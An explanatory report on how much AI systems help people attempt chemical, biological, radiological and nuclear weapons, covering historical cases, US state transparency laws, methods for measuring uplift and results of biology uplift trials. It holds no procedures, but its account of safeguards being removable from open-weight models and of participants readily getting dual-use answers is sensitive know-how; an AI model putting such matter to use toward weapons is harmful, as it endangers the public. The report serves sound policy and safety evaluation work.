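# AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and what transparency laws can do about it

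## The weapons, the AI systems and the question for lawmakers

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons cause harm through poison, disease, radioactive contamination or a nuclear explosion. They are hard to make, partly because making them takes expertise. AI systems that answer technical questions might now supply some of that expertise to people who lack it. California, New York and Illinois have responded with laws that mainly require developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, to disclose how they assess and manage this danger. The danger depends on how much AI helps, which differs a good deal from one weapon to another.

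### Four weapons and what stands in the way of each

Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material. Many use an ordinary explosive and are called dirty bombs. The main obstacle is acquiring the material, which is harder than building the device, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Dirty Bombs*. The harm is mostly economic and psychological. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fact sheet *Dirty Bombs*, most such devices would not release enough radiation to kill anyone or cause severe illness, but they could spread panic and require a costly clean-up. The Congressional Research Service's *Dirty Bombs* (2011) also rates them far less harmful than nuclear weapons.

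The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says a nuclear explosion is millions of times more powerful than that of a dirty bomb. The obstacle is again getting the material, but this is much harder for a nuclear bomb. It needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which advice alone can't supply, and producing either takes industrial facilities of the kind that states run.

Chemical weapons depend more on knowledge. Former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, quoted in *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) from the think tank Center for a New American Security, said that an appropriately trained person can follow a recipe to make chemicals, while growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". The chemist still needs equipment and regulated ingredients. A chemical weapon can do terrible harm, but the harm is local because the poison does not multiply after its release.

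The chief obstacle to making a biological weapon is skill, because the maker has to work with living things that die, mutate or fail to grow. The worst outcome is a pandemic. Steph Guerra of the research institute RAND (2026) illustrates the possible scale with natural outbreaks: about 7 million confirmed deaths from Covid-19, an estimated 50 to 100 million from the 1918 influenza, and 300 to 500 million from smallpox in the twentieth century. Many biological agents do not pass from person to person, but for those that do, the quantity released does not limit the number of deaths.

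That is one reason biology dominates the debate about AI. The other is that an AI acting as a patient expert might matter to people who want biological weapons, if a lack of skill is holding them back. It would matter much less to someone who lacks plutonium. Research has followed this concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, finds that evaluators have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones.

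Such weapons are still not easy to get. Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, judged that a true weapon of mass destruction was beyond terrorists' abilities in all but a few scenarios, but added that technology could change this.

### Aum Shinrikyo

In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek counts two known non-state efforts to make and spread airborne biological weapons, the most relevant kind of case. The more extensive effort was by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that began as a Tokyo yoga studio and came to believe it should hasten the apocalypse. Most of the detail comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by Danzig that draws on interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders.

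The cult seemed to have the resources, expertise and intent it needed. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor. Members had already committed murder by ordinary means, and they repeatedly attempted biological attacks between 1990 and 1993.

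Bleek finds no evidence that the cult's biological programme harmed anyone, including members who accidentally exposed themselves, even though one effort alone produced an estimated 450 metric tons of liquid. The cult also bought land in Australia, hoping to find uranium for a nuclear weapon. The chemical programme was the one that killed people. Members released a nerve agent in the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995, and thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, as Zanders records in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

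Bleek thinks the cult's biological weapons programme failed for several reasons, and that it would probably still have failed if the cult had corrected any one of its mistakes. He puts particular weight on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire in the lab and seldom write down. The programme's head had a scientific education, but not in handling bacteria. Bleek also blames incompetence, and he warns that another group might be less inept.

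In 2001, however, someone posted letters containing a biological agent to American politicians and news organisations. *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* attributes them to a very highly trained researcher at the leading US biodefence laboratory. If that is correct, one person with the right training and access succeeded where a cult with thousands of members and millions of dollars had failed.

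The question for AI is therefore how much of that training it can replace. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguishes different kinds of tacit knowledge. An AI assistant would be of little help with muscle memory, such as the feel of a pipette. But an expert could put many undocumented laboratory tricks into words, and an assistant might pass those on, along with knowledge scattered across several disciplines. He suggests that Aum's lead scientist might have succeeded at one step with such help. This is conjecture, and the programme had so many other problems that success at one step would not have produced a weapon.

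Others doubt that tacit knowledge was ever much of a barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. By Danzig's distinction, he was following a recipe, which shows little about work with living organisms. Their other evidence, earlier attempts to document the steps of virus work, is more relevant. A bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks takes a middle position, arguing that an AI-designed virus still needs a trained technician to make it, but that tens of thousands of people have that training.

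### What the AI systems are

Developers make a general-purpose model by training a program on very large datasets until it learns patterns that are useful for many tasks. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns mainly from text, including scientific papers. Unlike a search engine, which returns pages, a language model can combine many sources, explain them to a beginner, and raise points the user did not know to ask about. Sandbrink worried that these abilities would put existing capabilities within reach of more people. Some newer systems, called agents, can also carry out tasks with little supervision. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, agents can already operate scientific software and laboratory equipment.

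Specialised biological models learn from genetic or protein sequences to predict how a molecule will behave, or to propose new proteins, genes and longer stretches of genome. Researchers used them during the Covid-19 pandemic to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many from 2023 and 2024 as from the previous four years combined. Sandbrink saw a different danger in these tools, which is that a skilled group might use them to make something worse than nature has produced, though a novice could do little with them. That would increase the maximum possible harm even if no more people became capable of causing it. The War on the Rocks writer, who works with such tools, considers them more important for biological design than any chatbot, and notes that their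 makers needed only a fraction of the resources that go into a frontier model.

The distinction between the two is becoming less clear. Developers are adding chat interfaces to biological design software, which lets people without specialist training ask for what they want in ordinary language. Little research has examined how much this widens access in practice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the effect on overall risk unclear.

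AI models also differ in who controls them after release. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that turn an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it. This helps researchers with small budgets and users who don't want to send sensitive data to another company. But the developer cannot recall the model, see what people do with it or prevent them from removing its protections. Most biological AI tools are open-weight. For general-purpose models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds, and if benchmark scores are any guide to dangerous help, a protection that works only on closed models delays access to a given level of dangerous help by at most about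 a year.

Those protections, called safeguards, are measures to stop a model from giving dangerous help. A developer can leave data on pathogens out of the training set, or train the model to refuse certain requests. Once the model is in use, filters can check questions and answers, and the developer can reserve its most sensitive tools for selected researchers. Developers combine several safeguards because each one fails some of the time.

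Safeguards can also hamper legitimate research if they block too much. Biology is a dual-use field, meaning that the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons, so a scientist working on a vaccine will ask many of the questions that filters are meant to block. Blocking too little leaves the danger in place, and at present developers mostly decide where to draw the line.

### From early warnings to state law

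In an early demonstration in 2022, Urbina and colleagues showed that an AI drug-discovery tool could generate blueprints for plausible new toxic chemicals. A year later, students with no scientific training spent an hour using language models and obtained information relevant to causing a pandemic. Sandbrink, who recounts both episodes, notes that no comparison group had searched for the same information on the internet. The exercise therefore could not show uplift, which is how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other resources available to them. Meanwhile, OpenAI had run a prototype of pre-release risk testing on GPT-4. Sandbrink described the risks in his paper as still largely speculative.

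The federal government acted on the concern anyway. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required federally funded researchers to use screened DNA, a first step towards mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. It also led to a Department of Homeland Security report on AI and CBRN threats, which reached the White House in April 2024 and became public that June, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024). Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) includes the department's warning that wide access to advanced AI might make hostile actors better at planning and carrying out CBRN attacks. President Trump later rescinded the executive order.

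In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill by state senator Scott Wiener, and asked Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead an expert report on workable guardrails. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) followed in June 2025. It states that evidence of AI models contributing to CBRN risks from novices had grown, even in the three months since its draft.

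Much of the evidence that Bommasani and colleagues cite came from the companies themselves. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A warning from Google, cited in the same passage, concerned cyberattacks. All of this evidence is about what models can do in tests, not about actual or attempted attacks. In the same document, Bommasani and colleagues place AI-enabled biological attacks among the risks with unclear but growing evidence, and report that some experts expect such societal-scale harms within months while others put them decades away.

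They advised looking at marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond that of older technology such as search engines, and favouring policies that would produce better evidence, under the motto "trust but verify". Wiener's next bill, SB 53, reflected this advice. *What They Are Saying*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office urging Newsom to sign the bill, quotes the sentence about growing CBRN evidence and presents the bill as a way to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, but creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

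Expert opinion on the risk remains unsettled. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that an international group of experts, meeting in London in April 2026, warned that frontier AI was lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that AI can reduce the need for expertise but finds substantial uncertainty about the effect on overall risk, because equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures remain obstacles. Both can be right, because a task may require less expertise than before and still be too hard for nearly everyone who tries it.

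Lawmakers therefore need to ask how much AI helps someone trying to build one of these weapons, and whether a law that mainly requires disclosure can reduce the danger. Publishing a document does not by itself block a request to an AI system or prevent anyone from getting materials.

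## What uplift means and how it is measured

Uplift is how much an AI raises someone's chance of completing a harmful task above the baseline, which is their chance without the AI. If a novice would succeed 2% of the time with a search engine alone and 5% of the time with a chatbot as well, the uplift is 3 percentage points.

Someone who has tried a task once has learned from it, so the same person can't attempt it afresh both with and without the AI. Researchers therefore divide people into groups at random, give the AI to only one group, and compare the results. If the groups are large enough, differences in talent and effort roughly cancel out, and the remaining gap is due to the AI.

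Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, notes that RAND has applied it to any improvement in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute to help for people who intend harm, and OpenAI, on the rare occasions it used the term, to improvement from one model to the next. The paper proposes a template for reporting findings, and a claim that doesn't fit it usually goes further than its evidence. Under the template, a finding should state who took part, what AI access they had, what the comparison group had instead, how much the outcome changed and over what period.

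### Choosing the baseline

In biology, the usual baseline is the internet. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* used it in a 2024 study of 100 people, half of them biology experts with PhDs. Anthropic also treats the internet as the right comparison because it is the easiest alternative to access.

This baseline is becoming harder to define, since search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had to block those summaries, and every chatbot they knew of, to keep AI out of their internet-only group. This makes the comparison clean, but fewer and fewer people use the internet without AI.

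Some developers compare a new model with an older one instead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either Beam or Kimi K3, another model. This comparison can show whether releasing Beam adds to the danger when Kimi K3 is already available, but not how much either model helps someone who would otherwise have only a search engine. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies, one of whom described this as a "boiling frog" problem. If each generation of models is compared only with the one before, every increase looks small while the total keeps growing.

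Uplift also differs from what a model can do by itself. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trial on computer-based biology tasks in which models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, who failed to get answers the models could give.

Dangerous output does not prove uplift. A model that repeats a published fact adds nothing for someone who would have found it anyway, and California's SB 53 excludes some publicly available information from its definition of catastrophic risk. But a model can still provide uplift when every fact it gives is public. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may reduce the time, skill and judgement a non-expert needs to turn scattered information into a coherent plan. Checking whether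 each sentence of an answer appears somewhere online would miss this kind of uplift.

### Relative and absolute gain

Suppose a task has four independent steps, all of which must succeed, and a person has a 50% chance of completing each. The chance of finishing the task is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. Suppose AI then raises the chance of success to 70% on three of the steps but can't help with the fourth, perhaps because it depends on hands-on skill. The chance of finishing becomes 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 17.15%. AI has multiplied the chance of finishing by 2.7 (the relative gain) and added 10.9 percentage points to it (the absolute gain).

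If the step that AI doesn't help with is much harder, with a 5% chance of success, the chance of finishing rises from about 0.6% to 1.7%. The ratio is still 2.7, because it depends only on the three steps that AI improved, but the absolute gain is only 1.1 percentage points. Among 1,000 people who tried, AI would produce about 11 extra successes in this case, compared with about 109 in the first.

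The dispute over tacit knowledge matters because, if the hands-on steps are hard and AI can't help with them, even excellent advice on the other steps will lead to few additional successes.

### From uplift to risk

The expected harm from a weapon is the product of four terms:

number of actors × chance that each makes an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it does

Uplift changes the third term. If the other three stay the same, a 2.7-fold uplift multiplies the expected harm by 2.7, but the harm it adds depends on the absolute gain in the third term and on the size of the other three. For example, a large uplift adds little expected harm if hardly anyone makes an attempt.

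AI could also change the other terms. People might attempt an attack because they believe a chatbot will help them succeed, and specialised biological models might increase the harm a successful attack causes, as Sandbrink feared. Uplift trials can't measure either effect, because researchers recruit the volunteers to make an attempt and never release a harmful agent.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the research organisation GovAI, puts numbers into a more detailed version of the formula for one scenario, in which individuals or very small groups engineer a virus and cause an epidemic. Righetti divides people by training, because both skill and the chance of an attempt vary with it. The figures below are his assumptions, rather than measurements, about a future AI that acts as a laboratory coach and helps to plan an attack.

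| Group | People | Able to make a virus without AI | Able to with AI | Extra people able to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 30,000 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 2 million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 1.8 million |

The PhDs gain the most in percentage points but the least in proportion, and they add by far the fewest people. Righetti also assumes that the chance of a person making an attempt doubles in the two larger groups, to 0.06 and 0.02 per million people a year, so uplift accounts for only part of his increase in risk. After allowing for people who would be caught and viruses that would fail to spread, he estimates that the annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90% range for the higher figure of roughly 1,200 to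 305,000.

Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and gave similar medians, with expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000. Their agreement is weak support, since they had read his model first and there has been no such attack to check it against. The model is more useful for showing which assumptions most affect the result. A trial can measure one of these, the share of people able to do the work, but not the number who would want to.

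### Novices and experts

Novice uplift is uplift for people without training in the field, and expert uplift is uplift for people who already have it. Experts start with a higher chance of success, which limits how many times over it can increase. A team with a 60% chance, for example, can't double it. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, states and groups with similar resources may therefore gain less in relative terms, but a modest improvement could matter more for them because they can combine it with specialist staff, private data and advanced laboratories. In the formula, a small rise in the third term matters more when the fourth is very large.

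Studies use "novice" for people with quite different backgrounds. For three of the four weapon types, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course in a relevant subject and excluded anyone with a completed degree in it. Hong and colleagues accepted people with up to two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques, and half of their participants were studying biological sciences. Both groups stand in for would-be attackers, whom researchers can't recruit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that AI company employees who serve as participants may have more technical skill than many of the people they are meant to represent.

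Expert uplift is harder to measure. An organiser of Hong's trial, writing for METR, which evaluates AI models, notes that expert teams are hard to recruit and that success is hard to define when the work is new. Experts also vary so much that the results of a small trial may mostly reflect who happened to be in which group. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a 2026 critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests comparing each expert's performance on two matched tasks, one done with AI and one without.

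That design deals with differences between people, but people also learn as they go. Gupta and colleagues used a related design in which one group of novices wrote a plan without AI and then revised it with AI on a second day. No group revised its plan without AI, so some of any improvement could come from the extra day. To guard against this, they counted uplift only if people who had AI from the start also did better than those who had none.

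### Benchmarks and graded plans

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that developers can give each new model. Benchmarks were useful for safety mainly because, while models knew less than experts, companies could treat a poor score as evidence that a model would be little help with weapons. By early 2025 this no longer worked in biology. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities.

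A high benchmark score does not establish uplift, because no user takes part in the test. Hong and colleagues note that experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask, whether the answer is wrong, or what to ask next. Most benchmarks also consist of short tasks, and none requires anyone to handle living cells.

Expert grading of written plans measures how well people perform with a model's help. Gupta and colleagues gave 527 people with limited training a fictional attacker's profile, a target and a budget, and asked them to plan an attack with or without an AI model. At least four specialists scored each plan for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing whether AI had contributed. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale.

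This method can cover a whole attack, including stages no ethics board would let anyone carry out. It can also separate the quality of a model's advice from how much that advice helps. Specialists rated enough of the AI-assisted plans at expert level to pass the study's threshold for all four weapon types, but only one type met the test for uplift. However, the grades are predictions about plans nobody has tried. Language models also write fluently, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists superficial fluency as something that can raise scores without any improvement in ability. Hiding from graders which group wrote each plan doesn't remove this problem.

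### Controlled trials on a computer and in a laboratory

In a computer-based controlled trial, people work with or without AI on problems that have checkable answers. Zhang used eight sets of biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Scoring these answers takes less judgement than scoring plans, and because participants are assigned to groups at random, researchers can attribute the difference in scores to AI. But a participant may copy the model's output, which raises the score without teaching them anything, and their lack of understanding may only become obvious when an experiment fails. Copying is enough for a real task that needs only correct information, but the result overstates AI's help with a task that also needs hands-on work.

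A wet-lab trial tests the hands-on work. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model part of virus production. Participants had an equipped laboratory and safety training but no protocols or human guidance. Assessors judged the samples without knowing who had used AI. Time is a bigger obstacle to such trials than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's $2.9 million figure for one leading biology benchmark, but setting it up took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

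Even this design leaves out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. A trial might therefore find uplift in lab work for someone who could never have reached that stage. The Forum critique also objects that participants, unlike an attacker, could not post questions online or message anyone. Hong and colleagues gave both groups the same online resources and gave the AI group the models as well, so the comparison was fair. But someone who can get advice from people probably has less to gain from a chatbot, so in this respect the trial would overstate uplift.

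Other features push the estimate down. Novices may need more than eight weeks to learn to use AI well. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. Newer models and tools built on them could also do more. METR leaves open whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world help overall.

### Why rare success hides effects

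Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect that really exists. It depends on the number of participants and how often they succeed. If a trial has 75 people in each group, and the true success rates are 6% without AI and 12% with it, the groups will average 4.5 and 9 successes. Chance alone often produces a gap that large, so the trial would detect the doubling only about 36% of the time (using a normal approximation and a one-sided 5% significance level). Detecting it 80% of the time would take around 280 people per group.

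Hong and colleagues' trial had less statistical power than planned because far fewer participants completed the core tasks than expected. They had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete them, in which case about 75 people per group would give 90% power. They later calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

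Low power also distorts positive results. In the example, the true gap is 6 percentage points, but an observed gap must reach nearly 8 to count as significant, so any trial that finds a significant effect will overstate it.

The smallest trials also have a floor effect, meaning that almost everyone scores zero. In the Beam trial, nine of the ten people using Beam and eight of the ten using Kimi K3 scored zero. The developer concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The low scores do suggest that neither model got many people far, but the trial was too small to rule out much. With one non-zero score among ten Beam users, the 95% confidence interval for the true share who would score above zero runs up to about 45%.

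Measuring each step recovers some of the lost information. In the four-step example with the very hard final step, a trial with 75 people per group would be likely to see about one success or none in either group, and would almost certainly fail to detect any effect of AI. But if everyone attempted one of the steps where AI raises the success rate from 50% to 70%, the trial would detect that improvement about 82% of the time. Hong and colleagues tracked progress through the stages of each task for this reason. This can show where AI helps, though people who get further may still all fail at the same later step.

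Researchers disagree about how much weight to put on significance tests. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies and that researchers should describe how AI changes what people do. It reports, for example, that volunteers became confused when the AI invented details about the laboratory equipment. Such observations are useful, but a regulator can't learn from them how large the uplift is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead asks for a significance level of 0.5% for new claims, ten times stricter than the usual 5%. At that level, again one-sided, the 75-person trial would detect a true doubling only about 10% of the time. The stricter level reduces false alarms, but in safety testing it may be worse to miss a real effect. The guidelines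 also recommend reporting the estimated effect with its range of uncertainty, so that readers can at least see how large an uplift the trial could have missed.

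## What independent trials have found in biology

In most public studies of AI help with dangerous biology, participants have produced only a written answer or plan. These include OpenAI's 2024 study of 100 people and, by Hong and colleagues' classification, a RAND study from the same year by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. The RAND study was a red-team exercise, in which participants play attackers. Because it was done on paper, it could not show whether AI helps with laboratory work, and it is now mainly of historical interest.

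### Written protocols and a first laboratory pilot

In December 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the result of another text-based trial, in which people without expertise tried to write instructions for recovering a virus from its genetic material. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who had only the internet.

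The figure of 4.7 compares odds, not probabilities. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* took it to mean that AI makes success almost five times more likely, which overstates the effect unless success is rare. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group had done so, which is 2.7 times the share.

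AISI scores protocols on a ten-point scale, where anything below five lacks an essential component. To check the scoring, it had selected protocols tested in a laboratory, but those tests don't show that the novices could have carried out the protocols they wrote. Transformer also quotes AISI as saying that, in its internal studies, novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. AISI hopes to release more of this work. Until it gives the success rate of a comparison group, nobody can work out the uplift.

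The early laboratory trials were tiny. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory recruited ten of the lab's employees, none of whom had worked in a wet lab. Five had the internet, and the other five also had o1, an OpenAI model. Each attempted a common three-day exercise with harmless laboratory bacteria. Three of the five AI users finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. One internet-only user failed on the first day, and three internet-only users and two AI users failed on the second.

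With groups this small, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would arise by chance alone about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five AI users had finished. The researchers report three of five for the internet group, but the successes they describe add up to two.

Specialists also helped anyone in either group who got stuck, and such help can replace some of what a chatbot would have offered. The researchers concluded that the exercise was too easy to distinguish well between the groups. AI users also told them that o1's answers were so long and detailed that reading them slowed the work down. The results are consistent with uplift, as the researchers say, but also with no uplift.

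### The largest laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues' trial had 15 times as many participants. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025 with money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and from Sentinel Bio. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and all had four hours of training in using AI before they learned which group they were in.

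The trial randomly assigned 76 people to the internet group and 77 to the AI group. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block risky exchanges, so the trial measured how much help the models could offer without those safeguards.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Hardly anyone did.

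| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio, AI to internet (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, everyone | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 1.28 |
| All three core tasks, pooled model | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task, pooled model | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

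The AI group completed the core tasks slightly less often, but the difference means little because there were only nine successes in total, and two more in the AI group would have put it ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes that a few lucky participants could have changed which group did better, and concludes with some confidence that the models did not have a large effect.

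The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. AI users succeeded more often and about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) and reached it among the 128 who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025). The second comparison deserves less weight because the people who dropped out may have differed between the groups, and random assignment can't even out differences that arise later.

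The last two rows of the table come from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues chose after seeing how few people had finished. It combines evidence from all five tasks and allows for differences in skill between participants, so it uses far more of the data than a count of nine successes. The 1.42 is the model's prediction for a typical task of this kind. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI raises the success rate on such a task, but the interval for the effect runs from a 26% reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

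Participants with AI also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. These results are not independent, because anyone who completes a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a single early advantage can show up many times. A better guide is the probability that AI helped people advance, which they estimated separately for each task at between 81% and 96%.

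Between week 2 and week 8, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells.

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters predicted a success rate on the core tasks of 12% with the internet and 27% with AI. They underestimated the difficulty of the work and expected AI to double the success rate, which it did not.

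### Four times as accurate on a computer

Also in February 2026, Zhang reported a large effect. On eight sets of biology problems, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models were from the same generation as those in Hong's trial, and several were the same models. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information, even though the models' safeguards were on.

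Ten people with backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science worked through the six sets of written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, worked on the two sets of longer problems. Each of them usually did one problem, either with AI or without it. The result therefore depends heavily on the first ten people. Their many answers give a good picture of how much AI helped them, but ten people are a small sample of novices in general.

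Four of the sets had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. On one widely used test of virology troubleshooting, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives an average of 22% for leading experts and 28% for novices with AI. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. The novices beat the experts because they had access to models that outscored both groups, not because they had become experts themselves. Even with that help, they scored only about half as high as the models did alone.

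Despite the fourfold gain, participants with AI were still wrong most of the time. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, puts average accuracy at 5% without AI and 17% with it. (Those rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably includes a statistical adjustment.) According to the critique, the only task that directly tested dual-use ability also produced the noisiest results. For one of the long problems, an expert-level virology exercise, the organisers gave participants the published paper that described the underlying system. Zhang notes that this probably left less room for AI to help, since finding the right source is part of what it does.

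### How both results can hold

Different baselines partly explain the difference in results. People using internet search scored very low on Zhang's questions, which left room for a fourfold improvement. In Hong's trial, 55% of the internet group grew cells, so no form of help could have raised the success rate by a factor of more than about 1.8.

This does not explain the result on the core tasks, where only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. A fourfold gain there would have meant about 20 successes in the AI group, but there were four. The models' advantage on written tests did not carry over to laboratory work on these tasks.

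One reason is that a test question ends when the participant submits an answer, whereas laboratory work needs a series of correct decisions, and someone then has to carry them out. Suppose a person needs three correct answers in a row and gets each right 17% of the time. All three will be right about once in 200 attempts. At 5% each, it would be once in 8,000. AI has improved the odds enormously, and the person still nearly always fails. (Real laboratory work is more forgiving than this, because people can see that something has failed and try again.)

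Novices also struggle to judge what a model tells them. Accepting a wrong answer matters more in the lab than on a quiz, where it only loses a mark. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the Los Alamos pilot, points out that a confident error at the bench can waste hours and tempt people to improvise unsafely.

The internet is also a better alternative to AI for laboratory work than for difficult quizzes. Videos show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them, which text conveys badly. YouTube may therefore be more useful than a model for learning technique, even if the model can provide more information about virology.

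### Wrong advice in the laboratory trial

The low success rate in Hong's trial seemed to support the view that hands-on skill is the main barrier to making biological weapons. In November 2026, researchers from RAND and SecureBio published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which compared the AI group's chat logs with their laboratory notebooks to see what the participants had done. SecureBio is a non-profit that builds biology tests for AI, and its staff had worked on Zhang's study.

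They began with the DNA assembly task. Its first stage needs no manual skill, because participants work entirely on a computer, choosing which of the supplied pieces to use and how to join them. By the original count, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group ordered materials and 56 ordered the correct ones. Only 12 produced the right product, so it seemed that 44 people had chosen correctly and then failed in the lab work.

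But many of those 56 had ordered several pieces, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore looked at what each person had used in the final attempt. They found that 27 people had used the wrong pieces, including the four originally counted as wrong. Another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded. Twelve of them did, a success rate of 41% at the practical stage, compared with 21% based on the original count.

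Of the 48 people who ordered materials and failed, 31 had a design that could not have worked and 17 had a sound design.

Some of the 31 would have failed at the lab work even with a sound design. If 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 13 more successes, roughly doubling the total. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right design may also have been better at the lab work.

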